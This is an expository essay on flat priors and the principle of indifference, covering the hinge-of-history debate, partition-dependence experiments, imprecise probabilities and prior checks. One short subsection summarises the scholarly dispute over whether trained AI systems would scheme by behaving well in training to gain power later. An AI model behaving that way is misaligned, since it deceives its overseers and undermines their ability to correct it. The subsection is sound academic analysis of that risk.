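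MacAskill's first prior was flat over centuries, giving each an equal chance of being the most influential. He gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which implies an expected lifespan of at least a million centuries, so our century's chance is one in a million. Later centuries have less future left to influence, so counting only the first tenth of this period raises the chance to one in 100,000.

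The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the prior should favour earlier times. Some pivotal events, such as human extinction or one group imposing its values permanently, can happen only once and would prevent later ones. Ord applied Laplace's rule of succession to the unknown chance of such an event in each century. After 2,000 centuries of human history without one, the probability for the next century is 1 in 2,002 under Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,002 under Jeffreys's.

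Ord thought counting people made more sense than counting centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the next century is more like a twentieth of history than a two-thousandth. That raises the probability to about 5% under Laplace's rule, or 2.5% under Jeffreys's.

MacAskill agreed that counting people was better and that early generations deserve extra weight, but he raised several objections to Laplace's rule, including that its answer depends on when the count begins. Starting with the first civilisations, about 50 centuries ago, gives 1 in 52 instead of 1 in 2,002. Another participant pointed out that MacAskill's own prior has the same weakness, since it depends on when history ends.

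MacAskill also noted that applying the rule separately to different kinds of takeover, such as one by fascists and one by utilitarians, would give each the same probability as a takeover of any kind. This is inconsistent, and is another instance of the partition problem. Ord accepted the point and suggested adjusting the starting probability for each kind of event, so that the rule describes only how the probability changes over time.

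Another difficulty for Ord is that the rule makes our own past surprising. If every value of the chance per century is equally probable, the probability of 2,000 centuries without a pivotal event is only 1 in 2,001. Ord conceded that this counts against the prior but didn't think it was enough to reject the prior. Someone unsure which prior to use would take the long period without a pivotal event as evidence for a prior that makes such events rare.

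The two priors apply to slightly different questions. MacAskill's is flat over which person or century in history is the most influential, while Ord's is flat over the rate of a certain kind of event. A century with such an event needn't be the most influential, since people might be unable to affect the outcome. But if extinction has a substantial chance of happening this century, it would be strange to give our century only a one-in-a-million chance of being the most important.

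In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill restated the prior in terms of people. He considered the claim that we are among the million most influential people ever and that an astronomical number of people will live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, a flat prior gives us a one in 10¹⁸ chance of being in the top million. With only a hundred trillion, the chance is one in 100 million.

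Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that including a vast future in the claim makes it a different claim. People who think this century is pivotal often think so because humanity might not survive it. If we knew a vast future was coming, preventing extinction now would no longer be urgent. We should therefore allow for the possibility that history ends soon, which changes the calculation.

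The probability of being the most influential is then the average of 1/N over the possible population sizes N, not one divided by the average size. Suppose this century has a 50% chance of being the last, and otherwise a million centuries remain, counting ours. If this century is the last, it is certainly the most influential of those that remain, so the probability is just over 1/2. Dividing one by the average size, about 500,000 centuries, would wrongly give 1 in 500,000.

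Mogensen applies this to MacAskill's top million people, comparing us only with people alive now or in the future. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the probability of being among the top million is at least 1 in 77,000, thirteen orders of magnitude higher than 1 in 10¹⁸. The correction is sound for the claim Mogensen considers. MacAskill can still defend his low prior for the narrower claim that includes a vast future, but that claim doesn't cover everything people mean by a pivotal century.

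The available evidence isn't nearly strong enough to overcome such different priors. MacAskill suggested in a 2019 post that we might be 100 times as likely to see the evidence that this century is special if it really is the most influential as we would be otherwise. That raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. If we treat Ord's 5% as a prior for the same claim, the same evidence raises it to 84%.

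### Counting the goals of AI systems

One dispute about trained AI systems is about what to count. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered the argument that many possible goals would lead a system to behave well in training as a way of gaining power later, while comparatively few would lead it to behave well for other reasons. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that this applies the principle of indifference to goals, which have no natural units to count. They compared it to counting all the functions that fit a network's training data. Most of these functions make bad predictions on new data, yet trained networks often make good ones. Critics including the AI researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the count should be of the programs or internal settings that training could produce, rather than of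 functions, and should give simpler ones more weight. Many settings can produce the same function, so a count of settings can favour functions that predict well even though a count of functions doesn't. Belrose later argued that a murder detective has a reason to treat individual people as the units, because the aim is to convict the right person, but that there is no similar reason to prefer one way of dividing up goals.

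## Do people's judgments depend on how causes are sorted?

Engineers may lean towards a flat prior even if they have never heard of one. When people divide probability among listed causes, their answers tend towards equal shares, so whoever writes the list influences the answers.

### A car that won't start

In the classic experiment, which dates from 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of things that can go wrong, for a car that won't start. It had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". People estimated how many of 100 failures each branch would account for. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012) reprints their account of the experiment.

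Other groups saw the same diagram with three of the named branches missing. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so the probability of that category should have risen by their combined share. Instead, people assigned most of that share to the remaining named branches.

| Who judged | Branches removed | "All other problems" on the full diagram | What it should have become | What it became |
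|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Novices | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Three branches | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics did better, but they still moved only about two fifths of the missing probability to the right place. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, Ofir (2000) also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a shortened list, though they didn't fully correct for it.

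The usual explanation was that people judge a cause by how easily examples come to mind, and a cause that isn't on the diagram doesn't come to mind. Two other results from 1978 fit this less well. Adding detail under a branch barely changed its estimated share, although the detail should have brought more examples to mind. But splitting one branch into two separate branches raised their combined share.

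### Sunday's weather

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, used the wording of a question to suggest different lists of possibilities. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The two questions describe the same event. According to Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Experimental Business Research Volume III*, the median answer from University of Chicago undergraduates was 30% to the first question and 15% to the second, which is close to one in seven.

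Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether the seven-way wording just makes any event sound less likely, using the claim that the hottest day would fall on a weekday rather than at the weekend. Equal shares for the two cases would give 1/2, and equal shares for seven days would give 5/7, or 71%, so here the seven-way wording should raise the answer. The average answer was 61% with the two-way wording and 72% with the seven-way wording, so the effect reversed as predicted.

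The samples were small, with 94 people for the group of questions that included Sunday's weather and 42 for the weekday question. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans recruited online. Each participant saw one kind of wording throughout.

| Event | Equal share under the two-way wording | Median answer | Equal share under the many-way wording | Median answer |
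|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% | 24% | 14% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a title contested by seven teams | 50% | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| IBM's share price rises most out of 30 | 50% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 50% | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| An applicant gets one of ten jobs, with 100 applying | 50% | 70% | 10% | 50% |

All five medians differed in the predicted direction, but the IBM difference was not statistically significant, and the result for the sports question depended on the statistical test. Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003, and the effect on a question about a gamble did not replicate. In the original study, 23% of people preferred a chance of $50 to a certain $10 under the two-way wording, compared with 11% under the many-way wording. In the new study, where the choice was hypothetical, the figures were 21% and 24%.

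Ding and Feldman call this a mostly successful replication, although they decided only after seeing the data that two successes out of three questions would be enough for the study containing the IBM item. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a replication database, lists the outcome as mixed. Either description seems fair, since the weather and job questions leave little doubt that the effect exists, but the 2003 effect sizes were probably exaggerated.

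### Trained analysts

Decision analysts often choose the categories to which experts assign probabilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that the choice of categories affects analysts' own judgments too. They asked members of the Decision Analysis Society how large the society would be in five years. Half the members assigned probabilities to five ranges, of which only the last was above 1,000, while the other half were given five ranges, of which four were above 1,000. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

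Another of their experiments tested whether listing possibilities separately has an effect beyond bringing examples to mind. People judged the probability that the next top-ranked business school would not be Wharton. Wording this as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school" didn't raise their estimates, even though it supplied the examples. When people instead gave a separate probability for each school, each on its own line, the total was significantly higher.

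### Starting from equal shares

Fox and Clemen suggest that people begin by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust for what they know, but not by enough. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, turn this into a weighted average. For one category on a list of K, the stated probability is

P = w × 1/K + (1 − w) × J.

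J is the person's considered judgment, the probability they would give if the list had no influence, and w is the weight on equal shares. If the event covers k of the K listed categories, k/K replaces 1/K.

We can use the society's answers to estimate w. The event "more than 1,000 members" covered one category in five for the first group and four in five for the second, so their equal-shares starting points differed by 60 percentage points. The median answers differed by 15 points, so w is 15/60, or 0.25, and J is about 9%. This estimate is rough because it treats the two medians as if they came from the same person.

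The weight should be smaller when people know more. Fox and Clemen tested this with MBA students who had studied probability and decision trees. The students estimated the probabilities that two stock indices, the American NASDAQ and Jakarta's JSX, would end the year in various ranges. There were two lists of four ranges. One list had a single range for "4,000 or below", and the other split it into three.

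| Index | Median knowledge rating (0–10) | "4,000 or below" as one range of four | As three ranges of four | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ | 7 | 25% | 50% | 0.5 |
| JSX | 0 | 25% | 75% | 1 |

The median student gave equal shares for the Jakarta index and made no adjustment. Half the effect remained for the NASDAQ, even though the students felt they knew that index well.

Some evidence also suggests that adjusting takes effort. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe an experiment in which people requested shares of a common pool of resources. Those who had to remember a long string of numbers at the same time asked for amounts closer to an equal division. This support is indirect because people were choosing amounts of a resource, not judging probabilities.

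Equal shares can't fully explain the 1978 result. On the full diagram, "all other problems" and the three removed branches made up four of the seven categories, or 57%. On the shortened one, "all other problems" was one of four, or 25%. Someone who gave each category an equal share and never adjusted would therefore change the total by 32 points. The mechanics' total changed by 23 points, which is consistent with the formula, but the novices' totals changed by 33 and 38. Some novices had probably also forgotten the missing causes, as the older explanation held.

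*Interior Additivity* also uses the formula to reduce the bias. Suppose an analyst asks only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the society will have fewer than 600 members and whether it will have fewer than 800. Equal shares add w/2 to both answers, so subtracting the first from the second removes that term and leaves the considered judgment for the range from 600 to 800, multiplied by 1 − w. The analyst can do the same for the other ranges, then rescale the results to add up to one. Better questionnaires alone may not be enough. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, found that people's answers stayed close to such starting points even when the questions were carefully designed.

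### Do markets correct the bias?

Traders with money at stake have a reason to correct one another's mistakes. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) looked for the effect in prediction markets, where people trade tickets that pay out if an event happens. If a ticket pays one unit, its price can be read as the event's probability.

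The Journalist's Resource, in a summary with the same title, reports that the laboratory experiment had 192 participants, who traded on financial, sporting and weather events. The researchers divided the possible values of each quantity into four ranges, then merged the lowest two for one group of traders and the highest two for another. In one market, tickets for a temperature in Münster between 20 and 23.9 °C sold for an average of 0.354, and tickets for 24 °C or more sold for 0.496, for a total of 0.85. Traders who had a single ticket covering both ranges paid 0.707.

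The average gap was 0.149 for weather, 0.229 for sport and 0.267 for finance. Each group had three ranges, so the event made up two thirds of one list and one third of the other. If prices followed the same formula as individual judgments, w would be about 0.45 for weather and 0.80 for finance.

In the markets, finance showed the largest effect, which is hard to reconcile with Ding and Feldman's suggestion that partitions may matter less for financial questions. They suggested this because both of their IBM items failed to show an effect. A simpler explanation is that many of those who saw the two-way version were probably thinking about all 30 companies anyway, since about 41% of people in their data gave IBM a probability of 8% or less under either wording.

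In a second market experiment, 456 people traded on basketball playoffs and the football World Cup over several weeks. Their probability judgments for two separate ranges added up to more than other people's judgments for the combined range, by a median of 0.20 for basketball and 0.15 for football.

Sonnemann and colleagues also examined existing markets. The traders in 153 markets on economic statistics were well informed and worked at major financial institutions, according to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*. The prices predicted the statistics fairly well but leaned towards equal probabilities. In horse racing, gamblers bet too much on horses that are unlikely to win, especially in races with fewer horses, where an equal share of the probability is larger. The two experiments are stronger evidence, because nobody randomly assigned these markets or races to different partitions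 and each result could have other explanations.

### Is it reasonable to follow the list?

A list of categories can be informative. A mechanic who lists possible faults presumably includes the common ones, and a questionnaire about the size of a society presumably has ranges near the true figure. Members of the Decision Analysis Society who saw four of their five ranges below 1,000 might sensibly have concluded that the researchers expected a number in the hundreds. The experiment can't show whether the members were biased or had drawn a reasonable inference from the ranges.

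The stock-index experiment deals with this objection better. Each student used the last digit of their own phone number to match the indexes to the lists of ranges, so they could see that nobody had chosen the ranges to suit the index. Yet the median probability for the same range of the Jakarta index was 25% in one group and 75% in the other. Giving each range 25% isn't a mistake in itself for someone who knows nothing about Jakarta, but the probability shouldn't depend on a phone number, which is no evidence about share prices.

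Other experiments let people learn the frequencies by observation. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe one by See, Fox and Rottenstreich in which objects flashed on a screen, each in one of four shapes and one of two colours. Participants' later estimates of how often they had seen each kind leaned towards 1/4 for shapes and 1/2 for colours. Longer training with slower displays reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Participants could hardly have learned more about the frequencies from the number of shapes than from watching the objects.

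In a study of student financial aid, participants divided money among income brackets after being told that the brackets were arbitrary and that they could give any of them 0% or 100%. One group saw six brackets, five of which covered families earning up to $75,000, and gave those families 96% of the money on average. The other group saw a single bracket for all those families and gave them 48%. *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* reports a successful replication at a liberal arts college where aid policy was a heated topic and many participants received aid. Dividing money involves fairness as well as belief, so these results don't measure probabilities, but they show that the choice of brackets can affect people's answers even after a warning.

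A more sympathetic account is that the pull towards equal shares is a sensible response to having little evidence. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* models people as estimating a probability from a small number of mental samples, combined with a symmetric Dirichlet prior over the categories in the question. This gives the same weighted average as Carnap's continuum of inductive methods, with samples in place of observed cases. More knowledge means more samples and so less weight on equal shares, as in the stock-index experiment. With α = 1 and four categories, a weight of 0.5 on equal shares corresponds to only four samples.

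This explains why people might start from equal shares, and why experts do so less. Their answers can still be inconsistent, because the model uses a new prior for each way of asking the question and can give the same event two different probabilities from the same samples.

### Few causes, but strong ones

Research on how people learn about causes seems to suggest the opposite. In 2008 the psychologist Hongjing Lu and colleagues proposed that people expect causes to be few and individually strong. They modelled how people judge whether a candidate cause, such as a drug, produces an effect that other, unseen causes may also produce. The candidate has strength c and the background causes have strength b, where strength is the probability that a cause produces the effect when it is present. If the two act independently, the effect occurs with probability 1 − (1 − b)(1 − c) when both are present.

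Their prior density for b and c is proportional to

e^(−5b − 5(1 − c)) + e^(−5(1 − b) − 5c).

The prior is highest where one cause always works and the other never does. At those two points it is about 74 times as high as where both strengths are 1/2 or where both causes always work. Replacing the fives with zeros gives a flat prior. The version with fives fitted people's judgments across several sets of data. In particular, it explained why people judging whether a causal link exists give more weight to how strong the cause looks, and less to sample size, than a model with a flat prior does.

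In 2013, Derek Powell and colleagues tested a further prediction using several candidate causes at once. Participants judged a moderately strong cause to be weaker when they had also seen a very strong one, as people should if they expect few strong causes. Without that expectation, the strength of one cause should have little bearing on estimates of another that occurs independently.

These expectations are closer to a prior for one dominant cause than to a flat prior over spectra. They differ from a Dirichlet prior with a small α because the strengths of different causes don't have to add up to one. Two causes can both be strong, even though at most one can account for most of a plant's failures.

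The findings needn't conflict with the pull towards equal shares. At the plant, someone who is sure that one cause is behind nearly all the failures, but doesn't know which, would give each cause a third. So would someone who expects an even split. In the fault-tree and partition experiments, participants give only a probability or an average share, so researchers can't tell from the answers which of these two views a participant holds. The causal-learning experiments can come closer to separating them, because participants see data and researchers measure how their judgments change.

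The tasks also give people different information. A fault tree lists categories of causes but shows no cases, so the list has a lot of influence on people's judgments. In a causal-learning experiment, people see cases in which each cause is present or absent, so they can look for the cause that affects the outcome.

A direct comparison would use the same causes for both tasks. Researchers could ask people to divide the probability of the first failure among hardware, software and human error, then tell them that hardware caused it and ask how likely hardware is to cause the second. Among people who first gave each cause a third, a higher answer to the second question would mean a stronger expectation that one cause dominates.

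## Can a reasoner avoid committing to one flat prior?

So far, each reasoner at the plant has held a single prior. An engineer who sees no reason to prefer one flat prior to another could refuse to hold any single prior, or could pick one and check what it implies before relying on it.

### Ignorance without probabilities

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution. His argument uses symmetric descriptions, which describe the same possibilities and differ only in their labels. The same transformation must convert each description into the other. A cube's side and volume don't qualify, because cubing the side gives the volume but getting back to the side takes a cube root. When two descriptions are symmetric, an ignorant person knows the same things under both, so they have no reason to distribute their beliefs differently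 under one than under the other.

Suppose we know only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. Then y = 1 − x also lies between 0 and 1, and x = 1 − y, so the two descriptions are symmetric. The probability that x is below 0.1 must therefore equal the probability that y is below 0.1, which is the probability that x is above 0.9.

The quantity z = 1 − √(2x − x²) is also symmetric with x, since x = 1 − √(2z − z²). It is below 0.1 exactly when x is above 0.564, so the probability that x is above 0.564 must also equal the probability that x is below 0.1. Both requirements can hold only if x has zero probability of falling between 0.564 and 0.9. Repeating the argument with other numbers in place of 0.1 rules out other intervals, which together cover the range from 0 to 1. A distribution's total probability must be one, so no distribution can meet both requirements.

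Hardly anyone would describe a quantity by z, but Norton doubts that preferring one description can help, because someone might be too ignorant to know the reason for the preference.

He also works out how ignorance must assign degrees of belief over a finite list. If an engineer is equally ignorant about hardware, software and human error, each gets the same degree of belief. Merging the last two leaves "hardware" and "not hardware", and the engineer should believe these equally too. Hardware is on both lists, so "software or human error" must get the same degree of belief as software alone. These degrees of belief can't be probabilities, because the probability of "software or human error" is the sum of the two separate probabilities.

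Norton concludes that an ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every claim that is neither certain nor impossible. On this view, the principle of indifference is correct, and the paradoxes come from assuming that degrees of belief must be probabilities.

This explains the paradoxes well, but it doesn't give the engineer a way to learn from evidence. Norton admits that his state of ignorance resists Bayesian updating. In *No Place to Stand*, he writes that he long hoped to find a system of inductive reasoning that starts neutral and learns from evidence, but came to see that none can exist. A neutral system can use only the logical relations between claims, so it must treat all the most specific claims alike. Splitting those claims into finer ones changes how strongly the evidence supports everything else, just as splitting human error into three kinds changed its probability at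 the plant. The support keeps changing with further splits unless the system gives the same support to everything. Someone can choose where to stop splitting, but that choice brings in outside information.

### A set of priors

A less drastic approach keeps probabilities but uses many priors at once. The philosopher James Joyce, quoted in Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, holds that imprecise degrees of belief "are the proper response to unspecific evidence". In the usual method, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the reasoner updates each prior separately and drops any that gave the evidence zero probability. The reasoner can then report the lowest and highest of the resulting probabilities.

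Walley (1996) developed the imprecise Dirichlet model, which avoids committing to one flat prior. His main example is a bag of marbles whose contents are completely unknown, so nobody can list the possible colours. He therefore required that predictions not depend on how someone lists the outcomes.

The model fixes a total number of imaginary cases, s, and includes every way of dividing them among the categories. If a prior gives cause i a fraction t_i of the imaginary cases, the probability that the next case comes from that cause is (n_i + s × t_i)/(n + s). Since t_i can be anything between 0 and 1, the model reports the range

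n_i/(n + s) to (n_i + s)/(n + s).

Suppose hardware caused three of the plant's ten failures. With s = 2, the probability that hardware causes the next one ranges from 3/12 to 5/12, or 0.25 to 0.42. Before any failures, the range is 0 to 1. After 1,000 failures, 300 of them caused by hardware, it is 0.299 to 0.301.

The next table compares this range with the prediction from a flat prior over spectra, again using the ten failures. Hardware is one entry on each list.

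| Causes on the list | Flat prior over spectra | Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.25 to 0.42 |

Splitting a cause doesn't change its range either. If the engineer divides human error into three kinds, the imaginary cases for those kinds still total between 0 and s.

Norton objects that a set of probability distributions still doesn't behave like ignorance, because an ignorant person's beliefs should stay the same when every claim is swapped with its denial. If three causes have probabilities of 1/3 each, the swap gives each of them 2/3, and the total is no longer one. But a reasoner whose set includes every distribution gives each uncertain claim a range of 0 to 1, and its denial has the same range. The ranges therefore pass Norton's test even though the individual distributions in the set don't.

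### Can this reasoner learn?

Someone who starts with a probability range of 0 to 1 for everything may never narrow it. Suppose the set includes all possible priors, and the first ten failures are all hardware. One of these priors adds a million imaginary software failures, so it gives the next failure a probability of only 10/1,000,010 of being hardware. However many hardware failures follow, the set contains a prior with enough imaginary software failures to outweigh them, so the bottom of the range stays at zero. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, points out that the model reaches this state as s grows without bound.

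Walley's model avoids the problem by keeping s fixed, so that no prior in the set has more weight than s observed cases. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of imprecise beliefs can also change in response to evidence.

The drawback is that the model can't represent complete ignorance. It allows learning because it assumes in advance that causes tend to repeat. With s = 2 and three causes, the probability that the first two failures share a cause is between 5/9 and 1. The bottom of this range comes from dividing the imaginary cases equally among the causes, and the top from giving them all to one cause. A flat prior over spectra gives 1/2 and a flat prior over complete records gives 1/3, so the model excludes both before anyone has investigated a failure.

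The model doesn't require a reasoner to commit to expected shares for the causes, but the reasoner must still choose s, which sets the speed of learning, as Carnap's λ does. Bernard describes s as the number of cases needed to halve the width of the range. After ten failures, three of them caused by hardware, the range for hardware is 0.27 to 0.36 with s = 1 and 0.15 to 0.65 with s = 10. As s approaches zero, the range shrinks to the observed share, so after a single hardware failure the reasoner would be almost certain that the next failure would be hardware too.

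Bernard suggests setting s to 1 or 2 but says the choice isn't settled. One argument for s = 1 is that, with two categories, its range for the next case matches the range from a frequentist method that uses no prior. Another approach is to make s large enough for the model to include the standard priors for ignorance. But a flat prior over K causes adds K imaginary cases, so s would have to grow with the length of the list. The range would then again depend on how someone sorted the causes. Bernard replies that a flat prior gives unreasonable results for long lists, so the model needn't include it.

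### A coin toss that widens the range

New evidence can also widen a range, as the philosopher Roger White showed with a coin puzzle. In a version set at the plant, an engineer has no idea whether software caused last Tuesday's failure, so gives this claim a range of 0 to 1. A colleague who knows the answer covers the sides of a fair coin with the labels "software" and "not software", putting the true label on heads. The engineer knows about this arrangement but can't tell which side is heads. The colleague tosses the coin, and it lands with "software" facing up.

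Before the toss, the engineer gave heads a probability of 1/2. The engineer now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if software caused the failure, so the two claims must have the same probability. If the engineer updates each prior separately, the range for heads widens to 0 to 1. It would also have widened if "not software" had landed facing up, so the engineer knew before the toss that this would happen. The alternative is to narrow the probability of software to 1/2, but a fair coin toss seems to provide no evidence about Tuesday's failure.

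Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that this puzzle defeats Joyce's account of imprecise belief. Under van Fraassen's reflection principle, roughly, people's present beliefs should match the beliefs they expect to hold later. An engineer who knows that her probability range for heads will soon be 0 to 1 should therefore have that range already, but she should also give a fair coin a probability of 1/2 of landing heads.

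Joyce accepts that the range widens. In his view, seeing the label ties the coin to a question the engineer knows nothing about, so 1/2 is no longer justified. He also argues that the engineer's beliefs after the two labels differ, even though the range is the same. If a prior gives software a probability of x, Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of x after the "software" label and 1 − x after the other. The "software" label faces up if software is to blame and the coin landed heads, or if it isn't and the coin landed tails, so its probability is 1/2. The two probabilities for heads therefore average 1/2, and each prior in the set satisfies the reflection principle. The engineer seems to violate it only if we look at the range alone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that such summaries leave out part of what a person believes.

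This answers the charge of inconsistency well, but the puzzle still creates a problem for making decisions. Suppose the engineer buys a ticket only when every prior in the set approves. Before the toss, they would pay 40 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar on heads. After seeing either label, they would refuse, because some priors then make the ticket nearly worthless. They might pay to avoid looking at the coin, although looking costs nothing.

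### Two urns

The philosopher John Wilcox defends the principle of indifference against such wide ranges with an example about two urns. Each ball in the first urn is black or white, and each ball in the second is one of ten colours, including black. We know nothing about the proportions in either. Someone draws a ball from each urn and offers us a million dollars if the ball we choose is black.

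Most people would choose the ball from the first urn. The principle of indifference explains why, since it gives black a probability of 1/2 for the first ball and 1/10 for the second. A reasoner who instead gives black a probability range of 0 to 1 for both balls has no reason to prefer either.

Leaving out the endpoints, 0 and 1, doesn't help. Some prior in the set still gives the first ball a probability of 0.1 of being black. That prior can't give all ten colours a probability below 0.1 for the second ball, because the probabilities would then add up to less than one.

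This is a strong objection to ranges of 0 to 1, and it applies to Walley's model before any data arrive. It gives less support to exact probabilities, because someone who gave each colour a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the first ball and 0.05 to 0.2 for the second would also choose the first. Wilcox defends indifference only where there is a finite list of possibilities and one correct way to divide them, and relies on intuition to recognise such cases. The colours of the balls may qualify, but the causes at the plant are more doubtful, since engineers could reasonably disagree about whether human error is one cause or three.

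### Checking what a prior implies

An engineer who keeps a single prior can look for its hidden assumptions by examining samples from it, which Loredo and Wolpert recommend always doing. At the plant, the engineer would draw a spectrum at random from the prior, draw ten causes from that spectrum, and repeat both steps to produce many imaginary years.

The table shows how often one cause would account for at least eight of the ten failures.

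| Prior | Share of imaginary years |
|---|---|
| Three causes, α = 0.1 | 82% |
| Three causes, flat over spectra (α = 1) | 27% |
| Three causes, flat over complete records | 1% |
| Thirty components, flat over spectra | 0.002% |

An engineer who remembers a year in which one bad component caused nearly every problem should reject the last prior, because a thousand samples from it would probably include no such year.

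A small sample of imaginary years can miss important possibilities. Under a flat prior over the spectra of three causes, the probability that all ten failures share a cause is 1/22, so there is a 39% chance that 20 imaginary years will include no such year. The method also relies on the engineer's sense of what a plausible year looks like, so it is least useful to someone who knows nothing about machine failures.

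The engineer can also calculate what the prior implies for the quantity that matters to a decision, as cosmologists did with the optical depth. Suppose a service contract for hardware is worth buying only if hardware causes more than half of failures in the long run. A flat prior over the spectra of three causes gives a 25% probability that hardware's share is that high. If the engineer instead lists 30 components, ten of which are hardware, the probability is only 3%.

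This check covers only the quantity the engineer thinks to calculate, and correcting the prior for one quantity can distort it for another. The engineer could make the prior flat over hardware's share, which would raise the 25% to 50%. But they couldn't also make it flat over both of the other shares, because the three must add up to one.

### Trying rival priors

Another check, called sensitivity analysis, is to repeat the calculation with different priors. Suppose investigators have traced seven of the ten failures to hardware, and the engineer wants to know whether hardware causes more than half of failures in the long run.

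| Prior over three causes | Probability that hardware's share is more than half |
|---|---|
| α = 0.001 | 91% |
| α = 1 | 81% |
| α = 10 | 17% |
| Flat over complete records | 0% |

If the engineer had tried only the first two, the contract would have looked safe to buy. The third shows that this conclusion depends on how strongly the engineer expected an even split.

The imprecise Dirichlet model is a systematic version of this check. With s = 2, it gives a range of 73% to 97%. But it includes only priors that add two imaginary cases, while the prior with α = 10 adds 30, so the model does not capture the disagreement in the table.

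Rival priors can disagree even when there are many cases. Bernard sorts 115 cases by two yes-or-no features. Four cases have only the first feature, four have only the second, none has both and 107 have neither. Four standard priors for ignorance give probabilities of 0%, 35%, 57% and 80% that the features occur together less often than they would if unrelated. If they were unrelated, we would expect only about 0.14 cases with both, so finding none is weak evidence. Walley's model gives a range of 0% to 87% with s = 1, which at least shows that the data don't settle the question.

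Agreement between priors can be misleading if they share an assumption. All four priors in the plant's table treat the failures as exchangeable, so comparing them wouldn't reveal that the causes changed when the plant replaced its software in June. When the priors disagree, the engineer can't tell from the analysis which to believe. Adding more priors makes the engineer less likely to overlook an assumption, but including every possible prior brings back the range of 0 to 1.

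### A prior over α

An engineer who doesn't know whether to expect one dominant cause or an even spread can put a prior on α and infer α from the data. This is a hierarchical prior, and the prior that is roughly flat over entropy is one example.

Suppose the engineer gives α = 0.1, α = 1 and α = 10 a probability of 1/3 each. Ten hardware failures in a row have a probability of 0.20 if α = 0.1, 0.015 if α = 1 and 0.00015 if α = 10. The table shows how this record, or a mixed one, changes the engineer's beliefs about α.

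| α | Before any data | After ten hardware failures | After four hardware, three software and three human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 93% | 1% |
| 1 | 33% | 7% | 22% |
| 10 | 33% | 0.1% | 77% |

The engineer then averages the predictions from the three values, weighting each prediction by its value's new probability. The probability that the next failure is hardware is 97% after the ten hardware failures and 36% after the mixed record.

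Learning α from the data takes several failures. The first failure provides no evidence about α, because every value gives each cause a probability of 1/3. A second failure with the same cause raises the probability of α = 0.1 only to 50%.

The engineer must also choose a prior on α, and again there is more than one way to make it flat. A prior that is flat over α from 0 to 100 puts 90% of its probability above 10, so the engineer would start by expecting a nearly even split. A prior that is approximately flat over the logarithm of α can instead favour a single dominant cause, as we saw earlier.

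A hierarchical prior can also exclude the true spectrum. Suppose one pump causes half of the failures at a plant with 1,000 parts, and the other 999 parts share the rest equally. No value of α describes this spectrum well. A small α allows for the dominant pump but implies that a few parts also cause most of the remaining failures, while a large α implies that no part dominates. Seeing more failures would make the engineer more confident in a compromise value, because updating only shifts probability among the possibilities that the prior includes.
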